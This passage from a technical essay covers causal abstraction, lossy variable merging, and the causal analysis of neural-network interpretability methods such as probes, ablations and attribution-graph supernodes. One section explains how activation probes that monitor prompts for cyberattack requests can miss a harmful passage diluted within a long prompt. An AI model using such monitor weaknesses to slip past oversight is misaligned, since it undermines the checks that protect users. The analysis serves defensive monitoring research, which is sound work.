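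The second experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with added colour. The variables are the digit D, the colour C and the image I, a cluster of 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels. D and C each independently take the value matching a shared hidden number from 0 to 9 with probability 0.85, and are otherwise random. About 75% of zeros are therefore red, and about 75% of fives are cyan. The C-DAG has arrows from D and C to I and a two-headed edge between D and C.

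Xia and Bareinboim asked each model for images of zeros under one query from each causal layer. The graph identifies all three queries, and their formulas have the same form:

Σ_c P(I = i | c, D = 0) × (weight of colour c)

| Causal layer | Query | Weight of colour c | Expected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | P(I given D = 0) | P(c given D = 0) | Zeros, about 75% red |
| L2 | P(I_{D=0}) | P(c) | Zeros in all colours equally |
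| L3 | P(I_{D=0} given D = 5) | P(c given D = 5) | Zeros, about 75% cyan |

The L3 query is about what images of fives would have looked like if the digit had been 0. The colour stays the same because changing the digit does not affect it.

They compared three models, each trained on 100,000 samples:

- **A conditional GAN**, which learns to generate images for a given digit and ignores the causal graph. Its samples looked similar for all three queries, so it treated an intervention on the digit as if it were an observation.
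- **A standard NCM**, which follows the C-DAG and generates pixels directly. Under the L2 query it produced several digits other than 0, and under the L3 query some of its digits resembled fives. Many of its images were a mosaic of colours.
- **A representational NCM**, which reduces each image to 64 numbers. Its samples were the closest to the true ones for all three queries, and it also trained faster.

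Xia and Bareinboim attribute the standard NCM's failure to having to learn image generation and causal structure at once. The representational NCM learns them in separate stages. Their explanation is plausible, but the representational NCM's encoder was also trained to make the digit and the colour easy to predict from the 64 numbers. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from that extra training signal.

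The evidence consists of sample images shown next to true ones. Comparing them can reveal a wrong digit or a model that returns red zeros for every query. It cannot reveal whether 75% or 60% of the counterfactual zeros are cyan, or whether the model covers the full range of handwriting. Counting colours and digits in a large sample would check the percentages, since the simulation fixes the correct proportions. Visual inspection also cannot establish that the encoder is one-to-one. The encoder compresses 3,072 pixel values into 64 numbers, and two images that differ only slightly may get nearly the same representation.

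The L3 query is also a fairly easy counterfactual, because it concerns fives as a group and only their colours carry over. A harder question is what one particular five, in one person's handwriting, would have looked like as a zero. A model could pass the test above and still get this wrong.

### Merging values with known symmetries

Proposition 5 applies only when nothing is known about the functions. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* how partial knowledge of the functions makes some merging safe. They define a structural invariance as a transformation of a cluster's value that never changes the output of any function that takes the cluster as input. They prove that merging all values connected by such transformations satisfies the AIC, and that no coarser merging is guaranteed to do so. A researcher who overlooks some invariances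 merges fewer values than possible but makes no error.

For example, if three districts each vote for candidate A or B and only the totals affect the outcome, then it doesn't matter which districts voted for A. The eight possible combinations of votes reduce to four, one for each possible number of votes for A.

Kroeger and colleagues learn such mergings with contrastive learning. They apply two random transformations to the same input and train the encoder to give both results similar representations, and to give different inputs dissimilar ones. In a simulated election with two provinces of three districts each, they compressed each province's votes into two numbers. Their method estimated the effect of one province's votes much more accurately than the original representational NCM, which did little or no better than an estimate that ignores confounding.

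They also estimated the effect of a treatment on recovery from pneumonia, using about 6,000 chest X-rays. Their method had a lower error than the original at every representation size they tried. Here they assumed that shifting, cropping, flipping or blurring an X-ray leaves everything downstream unchanged. If a crop removes the diseased part of a lung, this assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

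## Keeping a coarse model when the merging loses information

Some mergings are useful even though they violate the abstract invariance condition (AIC). A compressed image, for example, usually lacks details that may affect a later variable. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim allow such mergings by changing what it means to intervene on a merged value.

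### Reading one intervention as a mixture

Their running example has two insurance companies, z1 and z2, which sell three plans. Each company has half of the customers. The company affects which plan a customer gets, and the plan affects whether the customer's claim succeeds:

| | Plan x1 | Plan x2 | Plan x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive |
| Share of customers at z1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
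| Share of customers at z2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Probability that a claim succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A data scientist merges two plans, x1 and x2, into one value, "cheap". This violates the abstract invariance condition (AIC), so no high-level model can match the effects of both plans.

A hard intervention sets a variable to one fixed value, while a soft intervention draws the value from a chosen distribution. Xia and Bareinboim treat a hard intervention on a merged value as a soft intervention on the low-level values it covers. If v is the merged value of a cluster C, and pa stands for the values of the cluster's parents, the intervention sets C to c with probability

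P(σ_C = c) = P(C = c | τ(C) = v, pa)

Here σ_C is the randomly drawn low-level value. Each value thus gets the weight it already has among cases with the same merged value and the same parents. (This version assumes that the cluster shares no unobserved cause with other variables.)

At company z1, 80% of the customers with cheap plans have x1 and 20% have x2. At z2 the proportions are reversed. The probability that a claim succeeds when the company's customers get cheap plans is therefore

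- at z1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- at z2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Averaging over the companies gives 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5. The paper reports 0.596 because it weights the companies by 0.7 and 0.3, although its stated model for this example makes them equally likely.

### Moving the lost information into the background

Substituting a variable's function into the functions of its children removes the variable from an SCM. Xia and Bareinboim remove only part of a variable this way. They split the plan X into an observed part, X_H, which is "cheap" or "expensive", and an unobserved part, X^u, which says which cheap plan it is. A function δ recombines the two parts; for example, δ(cheap, x2) = x2. The result is a partial SCM projection, and a high-level model obtained from the low-level one in this way is a projected abstraction.

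Many projected abstractions exist for the same merging, because the definition leaves the distribution of X^u open. The formula above fills this gap. Given the complete low-level model, an algorithm then builds the high-level one:

1. Keep the background variables, and add one for the lost part of each cluster.
2. Draw each lost part with the weights in the formula.
3. To compute a high-level variable, use δ to rebuild the exact values of its parents, apply the low-level functions, and apply τ to the result.

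In the insurance model, the claim's function receives the value "cheap" and a random draw of x1 or x2, then computes the claim as before. By Theorem 1, the constructed model is Q-τ consistent with the low-level model for every high-level query in L3, provided each low-level query uses the soft interventions.

When the AIC holds, the weights make no difference, because all the merged values have the same effects.

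### The edges that a lossy merging adds

In the insurance example, no variables share a cluster, so the C-DAG is the original diagram, Z → X → Y. This graph implies that the company has no bearing on a claim once someone has set the plan. That is true of the three exact plans but false of the merged ones, because the company still carries information about which cheap plan a customer has. Cheap plans succeed with probability 0.74 at one company and 0.26 at the other.

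A researcher must therefore add edges to the C-DAG. The rules apply to every variable X that has merged values with different effects on one of its children:

1. If Z → X → Y, add Z → Y, because Z affects the weights.
2. If Z ↔ X → Y, add Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y, because the weights also depend on the unobserved cause that Z and X share.
3. If Z ← X → Y, add Z ↔ Y, because the lost part of X affects both Z and Y.

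New edges can trigger the rules again, so a researcher applies the rules to the variables in causal order. The duality theorem also holds for the resulting graph, called the partially projected C-DAG, and the researcher can run the ID algorithm on it with the merged data. In the insurance example, rule 1 adds an arrow from Z to Y, and back-door adjustment for the company gives the 0.5 computed above.

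Someone who does not know which variables violate the AIC can safely apply the rules to every variable, because extra edges cannot make a formula wrong.

Xia and Bareinboim also state that every added edge is necessary, but their argument shows only that each edge can be necessary. If both companies sold x1 and x2 in the same ratio, the weights would not depend on the company, and the arrow from Z to Y would be unnecessary. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for this case that uses only the merged data. In a chain of three aggregated variables, the extra arrow is needed exactly when the first and last are dependent given the middle one. Here the test shows that the arrow is needed, because success rates among customers with cheap plans differ between the companies.

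### An effect that becomes unidentifiable

Suppose the researchers record each customer's hospital instead of the insurance company. The company determines both the hospital and the plan, so it is now an unobserved common cause. The C-DAG is Z ↔ X → Y, where Z is the hospital.

The hospital is not a parent of X, so weights that depend only on parents would be the same at both hospitals, and cheap plans would appear to succeed half the time at each. But the customers and their plans have not changed. The general formula therefore also conditions on unobserved causes that the cluster shares with other variables, though only to the extent that those causes affect the other variables. This restores the values 0.74 and 0.26.

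Rule 2 makes the effect of X on Y unidentifiable. In the original C-DAG, nothing confounds X and Y, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), but Rule 2 adds a two-headed edge between them. In the data, 25% of customers have a cheap plan and a successful claim, while 50% have an expensive plan. Under the new graph, those with expensive plans might all succeed with a cheap one, or all fail, so the success rate if everyone had a cheap plan could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

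Without merging, the same data identify the effect of every plan. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge this drawback and suggest that a researcher who cannot accept it should choose a merging that satisfies the AIC.

### Two experiments with images

The first experiment tests whether the added edges matter in practice. The variables are a digit Z from 0 to 9, a coloured image X of that digit, and a label Y that indicates whether the image is red. Each image is either red or blue. Odd digits are red with probability 0.9 and even digits with probability 0.1. Blue images are light with probability 0.7 and red ones with probability 0.3. The label is wrong 10% of the time. The high-level model records only whether the image is light or dark, so it loses the colour, which is the only property of the image that affects the label.

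The query is the probability of the label "red" if someone makes the image light, given that the digit is 0. Light zeros are red about 4.5% of the time, so the correct answer is about 0.14. The plain C-DAG implies that the digit makes no difference once the shade is set. Across all digits, 30% of light images are red, so a model that follows this graph and reproduces the labels of light images must give 0.34 at any sample size.

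Xia and Bareinboim trained three neural causal models, with ten trials each. The error fell with sample size for the model with the projected C-DAG and for the model trained on the full images, but the model with the plain C-DAG did not learn the right answer. The projected model was also more accurate than the one trained on full images, which had to process far more pixel values than the query required.

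The second experiment reuses the coloured digits from the test of the representational NCM, which needs a nearly lossless representation. With 16 numbers per image, the representational NCM produced reasonable images for one query from each causal layer, but with a single bit it failed. The new method, projected sampling, trains an additional model that samples a full image given its representation and its parents. If an image takes 100 bits to describe and the representation keeps 10, this model fills in the other 90 at random. With projected sampling, a one-bit representation was enough to produce convincing images for all three queries.

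In another test, an untrained network with random weights reduced each image to between 1 and 256 bits. The images from the earlier method improved gradually as the number of bits grew, while those from projected sampling looked equally good whatever the number of bits.

This independence of size also shows that the representation contributes little. One bit cannot encode which of ten digits and ten colours an image has, so the sampler must get this information from the image's parents, and it generates the handwriting itself. No variable in the experiment depends on the image, so the experiment does not test whether a later variable would respond correctly to what the sampler fills in. The evidence is again sample pictures rather than a measured error.

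### Other ways to carry out the same intervention

The weights are a choice. A regulator who wants every customer to have a cheap plan could proceed in several ways, with very different results:

| How customers get cheap plans | Success at z1 | Success at z2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each company's existing proportions | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Everyone gets x1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everyone gets x2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
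| Customers with cheap plans keep them, the rest get x1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Customers with cheap plans keep them, the rest get x2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The projected abstraction predicts 0.5, the value in the first row. If the regulator's policy is the one in the last row, this prediction is too high by 0.2, and more data would not correct it.

Xia and Bareinboim discuss several alternative definitions. One could define the effect as the smallest or largest value that any assignment of cheap plans could produce, even one that used knowledge of how each claim would turn out. Here those values are 0.09 and 0.91, and they think a researcher is unlikely to mean such extremes. Equal weights don't reflect how common each plan is. Weights based on the whole population don't depend on the company, so they would make the effect of a cheap plan the same at both companies. Xia and Bareinboim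 grant that some applications may call for a different definition.

Existing proportions are a reasonable default if nobody knows how people will carry out the intervention, but they make the effect depend on current habits. If z1 began selling x1 and x2 equally often, the "effect of a cheap plan" there would drop from 0.74 to 0.5, even though neither plan had changed.

The default can give an effect the wrong sign. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that the effect of an aggregated treatment can be negative when the effect of every component is positive, even if people receive treatments at random. Suppose a shop sells two products, at €10 and €2. On days with one sale, it always sells the €10 product, and on days with two sales, it always sells two of the €2 product. If each sales total keeps its existing mix of products, raising the number of sales from one to two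 lowers revenue from €10 to €4, although selling one more of either product increases revenue.

Economists have the same problem when they estimate effects with instrumental variables, which influence the treatment and affect the outcome only through it. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers it highly plausible that different ways of reaching the same total have different effects in many such studies.

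### When confounding depends on the intervention

Zhu and colleagues show that the choice affects the size of an effect and can also determine whether two aggregated variables appear confounded. They call the variables confounded if the outcome's distribution after an intervention on the total differs from its distribution when the same total is observed.

Suppose two shops have identical sales data. Each sells two products, priced at €10 and €2, whose sales are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Each owner wants to know how total sales affect revenue.

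- Owner A sets the total by drawing the sales of each product from their usual distribution given that total. Each additional item then adds €6 to expected revenue, which is also what a regression on the observed data gives. Owner A concludes that nothing confounds sales and revenue.
- Owner B leaves the first product alone and advertises the second until the total reaches its target. Each additional item adds only €2. The regression still gives €6, so Owner B concludes that the relationship is confounded.

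Each owner is right about their own intervention. No unobserved variable affects sales and revenue in either shop. For Owner B, the sales of the first product act as a confounder, because they are correlated with the total in the data but do not respond to the advertising.

A third owner sells only the €10 product, so revenue is exactly ten times total sales. No SCM over total sales and revenue can match both this intervention and the data. If setting total sales always determines revenue, then observing total sales must too, but in the data the same total occurs with different revenues.

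Aggregation can also make a confounded relationship between detailed variables look unconfounded. Zhu and colleagues prove that this happens for some distributions, because the errors from the confounding and from the choice of intervention cancel.

They recommend Owner A's method if nothing is known about how an intervention will work. It never introduces confounding between a single cause and its effect if the detailed variables have none, and it does not require the low-level functions. When a researcher adjusts for other variables, the weights should depend on those variables too. In the insurance example, this gives the same formula as Xia and Bareinboim's. The regulator's other policies resemble Owner B's. At z1, 74% of claims on cheap plans succeed in the data, but only 42% would succeed if customers with expensive plans moved to x2. Cheap plans and claims would look confounded even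 after the researcher adjusted for the company.

### What "all three causal layers" now means

Under the earlier definition, a high-level model was L3-τ consistent only if it gave correct results for every low-level intervention that translated to a high-level one. A model that uses total cholesterol fails that definition but meets the new one, because the low-level query is now about a mixture of high LDL and high HDL. A doctor still cannot use the model to predict which of the two a treatment will produce.

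No high-level model could match the earlier example, in which doctors always prescribe the version of a drug that works for the patient. The general formula lets the weights depend on the patient's hidden trait, which makes a match possible. "Giving the treatment" then means giving each patient the version the doctor would have chosen, which cures everyone. The high-level prediction is the same as before, but it is now about a different low-level intervention.

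Merging can also change the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose someone had set the plan to "cheap" for the customers of z1 whose claims failed on a cheap plan. In any SCM over the merged variables, none of these claims would have succeeded, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. In the low-level model, however, the soft intervention draws a new plan for each customer. About 69% of these customers had x2, and most of those would have got x1 instead, so about half of the failed claims would have succeeded.

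Theorem 1 covers every query in L3, but it does not hold for this one if "failed" refers to what actually happened. The constructed model draws the lost part of X at random even when nobody intervenes, so it reproduces how many claims succeed but not which customer had which cheap plan. The two sides agree only if the low-level query also redraws the plan when computing the original outcome, and then that outcome is no longer the one the customer experienced.

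The conflict disappears in this example if the intervention lets customers who already have a cheap plan keep it and assigns one according to the weights only to the others. The success rates remain 0.74 and 0.26, and none of the failed claims would succeed in either model. Xia and Bareinboim consider using the value a variable would have had without the intervention, but reject this option. It gives no guidance for customers with expensive plans, is usually unobservable once someone has intervened, and can add confounding.

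Counterfactuals that compare two merged values need another convention. If "expensive" also covered two plans, the definition would draw the exact cheap plan and the exact expensive plan separately. One could instead link the draws, for example so that customers who get the better cheap plan also get the better expensive one. This would not change any prediction about a single intervention, but it could change how many customers would succeed with an expensive plan and fail with a cheap one. Anyone who claims L3 consistency for a lossy merging therefore has to specify both the weights and how the draws for different interventions are related.

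## A trained network as a causal model

In most applications of causal abstraction, nobody knows the functions of the low-level model. Trained neural networks are an exception, because a network's weights specify every step from input to output, so the complete low-level model is known to anyone who has them.

### How a network fits the definition

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network and a distribution of inputs together as an SCM:

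- The variables are the input, the output and the activations, which are the numbers that the network's units compute along the way.
- The functions come from the weights. Each one computes an activation from the activations that feed into it.
- The causal diagram is the network's computation graph.
- The only background variable is the choice of input. Its distribution describes the behaviour under study, such as answering arithmetic prompts.

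The input is a background variable that determines everything else in the network. If a language model picks its next word at random, the causal model needs a second background variable for the random numbers, unless the researcher treats the list of next-word probabilities as the output.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat a network as a deterministic model, without probabilities, and enter an input by intervening on the input variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also uses a deterministic graph, with input, inner and output nodes, to describe the algorithm that a network might be carrying out, so the detailed model and its proposed explanation are the same kind of object.

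### What remains to be inferred

A researcher with the weights can compute quantities from all three causal layers by running the network. Running it on sampled inputs gives L1, overwriting an activation during those runs gives L2, and running the same input several times with different overwrites gives L3. Geiger and colleagues observe that the weights and activations already account for everything a network does, but in a form that people cannot follow. The remaining preservation question is therefore whether a short description in terms people understand agrees with the network.

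The inference question arises again when some of this knowledge is missing. Outsiders studying a closed model can set its input and read its output but cannot see or change its activations, so they cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different internal routes.

Even researchers who have a network's weights can run only a sample of the possible prompts. There are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a claim about all of them is an estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how such estimates can mislead. It ran 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights and found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. The correlations were weak, and a standard correction for testing many activations at once would remove them.

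The high-level variables are usually unknown too, so researchers must find an abstraction function. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. This can happen because a network often has several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. More targeted interventions might settle which explanation is right, but more prompts would not.

The choice of inputs can also make a wrong explanation look right. In an example from the LessWrong post *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a model has two input bits, X1 and X2. Its output copies X1 through an internal variable, and X2 has no effect. But only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A high-level model in which X2 drives the output then predicts the output correctly for both, even when someone overwrites the internal variable. On the input (1, 0), this high-level model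 would predict 0 instead of the correct output, 1.

One commenter suggested adding the explicit condition X1 = X2 to such an explanation. The post's author replied that this makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good. More specifically, the high-level model merges (0, 0) with (1, 0), which have different effects, so it violates the abstract invariance condition (AIC) if (1, 0) counts as a possible input.

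### When interventions settle counterfactuals

Suppose a high-level model keeps the full input as a variable X. Let z and z′ be two settings of some internal variables, and let Y be the output. Setting both the input and the internal variables leaves nothing to chance, so P(Y_{x,z} = y) is always 0 or 1. These probabilities belong to L2, and they determine the counterfactual ones:

P(Y_z = y, Y_{z′} = y′) = Σ_x P(x) P(Y_{x,z} = y) P(Y_{x,z′} = y′)

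Multiplying the last two factors is valid because each only indicates whether input x produces the stated output. L3 therefore collapses to L2, provided we know that nothing inside the network affects its input. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which allows a measure-zero set of exceptions that includes deterministic networks.

L2 still does not collapse to L1. A unit always has the same activation on a given input, so passive observation cannot show what the network would do if that activation were different.

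The collapse requires only the input details that affect the other variables in the high-level model. If the model leaves out some of these details, or merges many prompts into a category such as "questions about capitals", the lost details act as unobserved randomness, and interventions may no longer determine counterfactuals.

### Two networks with the same average behaviour

Let the input be two independent fair bits, a and b. Two networks each have an internal unit Z = a. In the first, the output is Y = Z ⊕ b, which is 1 when exactly one of Z and b is 1. In the second, Y = b. Now take a high-level model that contains only Z and Y:

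| Quantity | First network: Y = Z ⊕ b | Second network: Y = b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each joint value of Z and Y | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(Y_{Z=0} = 1) and P(Y_{Z=1} = 1) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| P(Z_{Y=0} = 1) and P(Z_{Y=1} = 1) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Probability that changing Z flips Y | 1 | 0 |

The networks agree on all of L1 and L2 over these two variables and disagree completely at L3. The randomised trial in the first section has the same structure, with b as the hidden coin. A researcher who overwrites Z and averages the output over all inputs finds no effect in either network, although changing Z reverses the output on every input in the first.

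Keeping b as a variable makes the networks distinguishable at L2. Among inputs with b = 0, setting Z to 1 gives Y = 1 in the first network and Y = 0 in the second. The networks are distinguishable even without an intervention, because Y always equals b in the second network but only half the time in the first.

A third network shows why interventions are still necessary. It also has Z = a, but it computes Y = a ⊕ b directly from the input, without using Z. Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish it from the first network, and neither can observational data on all of a, b, Z and Y. Overwriting Z with its opposite value can, because this flips Y in the first network but leaves it unchanged in the third.

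As in the alarm example, larger average effects leave less room for disagreement. If Y = 1 on 5% of inputs when Z is set to 0 and on 95% when Z is set to 1, then changing Z must flip the output on at least 90% of inputs.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies questions about a particular run as counterfactual, such as whether its output would have changed if some activations had been different. A high-level model that records the full input can be used to answer such a question by intervening on that input, but a model that records only averages over prompts cannot.

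### What a cluster graph shows about a network

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons in a network reveals causal links to all the neurons downstream, so the resulting causal diagram merely reproduces the architecture.

A cluster DAG can still be informative for a network in which each network layer feeds only the next. With one cluster per network layer, the graph is a chain, which implies that the first and third network layers are independent given the second. Skip connections, which carry activations past intermediate network layers, remove this independence. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every network layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and all later network layers read from it. The cluster graph then has an arrow from each network layer to every later one and implies no independences.

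Splitting the clusters by word position removes some arrows, because in most language models later words cannot affect earlier positions. Using the whole residual stream at each depth as a node also recovers a chain, but each node then contains the network's entire state, so the chain gives no information about smaller groups of units.

If the graph leaves out the input, it also needs two-headed edges between most clusters, because their activations depend on the same input. Identification from observational data is then rarely possible, but researchers who can overwrite activations seldom need it.

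Admissibility matters more, because an acyclic high-level model cannot match the network at L2 if intervening on group A changes group B and intervening on B changes A. The model can reproduce at most one of these effects. Groups that each lie within a single network layer never cause this problem, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. A group that spans several layers can cause it. For example, if A has units in the first and third layers and B has a unit in the second, A can affect B and B can affect A.

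When every unit can affect all units in later network layers, a grouping is admissible exactly when, for every pair of groups, the last layer of one is no later than the first layer of the other.

Geiger and colleagues instead allow high-level models to be cyclic, noting that abstraction generally creates cycles even when the original model is acyclic. In one of their examples, a sorting algorithm becomes a cyclic model whose solutions are all the sorted lists. Such a model specifies which final states are consistent but no longer describes the order of the steps.

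Grouping neurons also can't isolate every concept. Many concepts correspond to patterns across neurons, and two patterns may share the same neurons, so separate groups can't isolate either one. Geiger and colleagues map the activations one-to-one into new coordinates and group those instead. If each map stays within one layer, the test for admissibility doesn't change.

### Supernodes in attribution graphs

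Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use groups of this kind to simplify attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second set of units, called features, to approximate part of a language model's computation. A feature often responds to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph shows the active features for a single prompt, along with the words of the prompt, the approximation errors and the candidate next words. Its edges are direct effects, calculated with the model's attention (which positions it draws information from) held fixed.

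Because the graph concerns one input, it contains no randomness, so L2 and L3 coincide. But its fine model is the imitation rather than the original network. The error terms make the two agree exactly under observation, when the prompt is unaltered, but they agree only approximately under intervention. One layer after a perturbation, their responses have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), and they diverge further in later layers.

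A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges, keeping those with the most influence on the output. Most of the deleted edges have weak but nonzero effects, so a missing arrow in the pruned graph does not mean what it does in a C-DAG.

They then group related features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three matter only because the word starts with D, so they become one supernode. The grouping depends on the analysis, but a supernode's features should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.

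These criteria do not require the groups to form an acyclic graph. Preferring members that promote one another even favours groups that span several network layers, since features that read from the same layer at the same position cannot affect each other. The formula for edges between supernodes averages the effects of one group's members on the other's, separately for each direction, so two supernodes can have arrows in both directions between them.

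Ameisen and colleagues report a case where this would happen. Using a version of their method that trains separate features for each layer, they found that on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature. This starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The graph is acyclic, so the chain must alternate between the two concepts as it moves through the network. Putting all the Copenhagen features in one supernode and all the Denmark features in another creates a cycle, so the grouping is inadmissible.

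The method Ameisen and colleagues prefer uses features that can write to many later network layers at once. It collapses the Copenhagen features into the first network layer, which removes the alternation from the graph. They acknowledge that if the alternation exists in the original model, this graph misrepresents the mechanism. In that case, the grouping looks admissible only because the fine model has changed.

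Supernodes can also involve value merging. Ameisen and colleagues summarise a supernode's response by its total activation, but the same total can have different effects because members can differ in the size of their effects. Requiring members to have effects in the same direction is weaker than the AIC. Their interventions avoid this ambiguity in the supernode they alter because they multiply all its members by the same factor, so the total determines each member's activation. An intervention further upstream can change the members' relative activations and restore the ambiguity.

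Later methods automate the grouping:

- Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.
- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons that depend on similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output. They want groups of balanced size without opposing effects, but do not ask for an acyclic result.
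- Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form the groups. They note that this ignores each feature's network layer and word position, as well as the effects between features.

All three methods group by meaning or function rather than by order, so their groups would be admissible only by coincidence. The groups can still be useful. Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of them, it found a supernode for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Arora and colleagues set every neuron in a "Dallas Texas" group to zero, which reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

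These results hold whether or not the grouping is admissible, because overwriting a set of neurons is a well-defined intervention on the network itself. But an inadmissible grouping undermines the supernode graph as a whole, which readers tend to interpret as a sequence of steps.

Checking for cycles is easy because the attribution graph contains all the necessary edges. If there is a cycle, the researcher can split a supernode by network layer, for instance into early and late Copenhagen features. A chain that alternates many times between supernodes would need a separate group for each step, making the supernode graph no simpler than the chain.

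## Which causal layer an interpretability claim needs

Researchers make several kinds of claim about what happens inside a network, and each kind depends on a different query. A coarse model can support a claim only if it matches the network on that claim's query. In the table, X is the input, H is a component's activations and Y is the output.

| Claim | Query | What the coarse model must match |
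|---|---|---|
| Property C can be read from the activations | P(C = c given H = h) | L1 |
| Overwriting this component changes the average output by so much | Average of Y_{H=h}, compared with the average of Y | One L2 query |
| This component carries the effect of the input | Output on x when H has the value it takes on x′ | A nested counterfactual, in L3 |
| On this prompt, the model would have answered otherwise | Y_{H=h} for this x, given the actual answer | L3 for one input |
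| The network implements this algorithm | All the algorithm's variables under all allowed interventions | L3 for all these queries together |

### Reading a property from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the property and the activations are correlated, which is an L1 fact, but the network might not use the property. In the third network of the previous section, a probe could read the bit a from the unit Z perfectly, although Z had no effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites a finding by Elazar and colleagues that how easily a property can be read is not correlated with how much the model's task depends on it.

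This may not matter for a monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the model computes anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model classifying each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to a language model lowered the error rate further, though the error bars were wide.

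A monitor that only sorts prompts needs only L1, the observational layer, because nobody intervenes on the activations. It can also give very different activations the same score, since matching at L1 doesn't restrict which values can be merged.

L1 probabilities depend on the distribution of inputs, which can change while the network stays the same. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on short prompts and conversations because training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. Existing kinds of probe then did poorly on long prompts.

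A simple linear probe scores each word and averages the scores. Suppose words in a harmful passage score +2, all other words score −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is positive. A 100-word prompt with a 50-word harmful passage averages +0.5. A 10,000-word prompt with the same passage averages about −0.99, so the probe misses it.

Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score of any single word or short window of words. This improved results on long prompts, but taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless word has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless prompt of 100 words triggers one 0.1% of the time, and one of 10,000 words about 10% of the time. They concluded that broad generalisation also requires varied training data, and that their work does not fully solve shifts such as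 conversations with many turns.

A shift in the share of harmful prompts can matter even if the probe's error rates stay the same. Suppose the probe flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. In a test set where half the prompts are harmful, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 8% of its flags are correct.

Evidence from a higher causal layer would not have prevented either problem. Even if an experiment showed that Gemini uses the activations the probe reads, the average would still dilute the harmful passage. The appropriate check for a monitor is a test on the inputs it will receive. L1 evidence is not enough, however, if someone wants to change the model's behaviour by altering those activations.

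### Measuring an average effect

An ablation removes a component's normal activation, and steering adds a chosen vector to it. A typical claim is that ablating or steering a component changes accuracy by ten percentage points over a set of prompts. Such a claim concerns one L2 query, so a coarse model that matches this query supports the claim even if the model is wrong about everything else. The supernode experiments in the previous section support claims of this kind.

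The query has to specify the new activation. Researchers may use zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input, and each choice gives a different query. A result for one does not carry over to the others.

A component may play a role in a computation even if its average effect is zero. Its effects on different inputs may cancel, as in the two-bit example of the previous section, or another component may do the same job. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares the second case to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time suggests that neither mattered.

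Suppose two units A₁ and A₂ are both 1 and a later unit B equals min(1, A₁ + A₂). Ablating either one leaves B at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. Finding such pairs by brute force takes many tests, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. If A₁ and A₂ are both 0, switching on either one raises B to 1, which shows that it can affect B.

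Sometimes a backup component takes over only after the main one is removed. Researchers have found such backups in language models and can detect them by ablating the main component and searching again. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated redundancy with simultaneous causes in a large language model. Effects in these models usually add up, so each component has a measurable share of the total.

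### Carrying the effect of an input

Consider a model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To claim that a component carries this effect is to say that the change from singular to plural reaches the output through the component. The relevant query is the output on one prompt when the component has the value it takes on the other:

Y_{x, H_{x′}}

This is a nested counterfactual because it combines input x with the value H would take under input x′. Researchers can compute it in a network by running the network on x′, recording H, and inserting the recorded value during a run on x. They call this activation patching or an interchange intervention.

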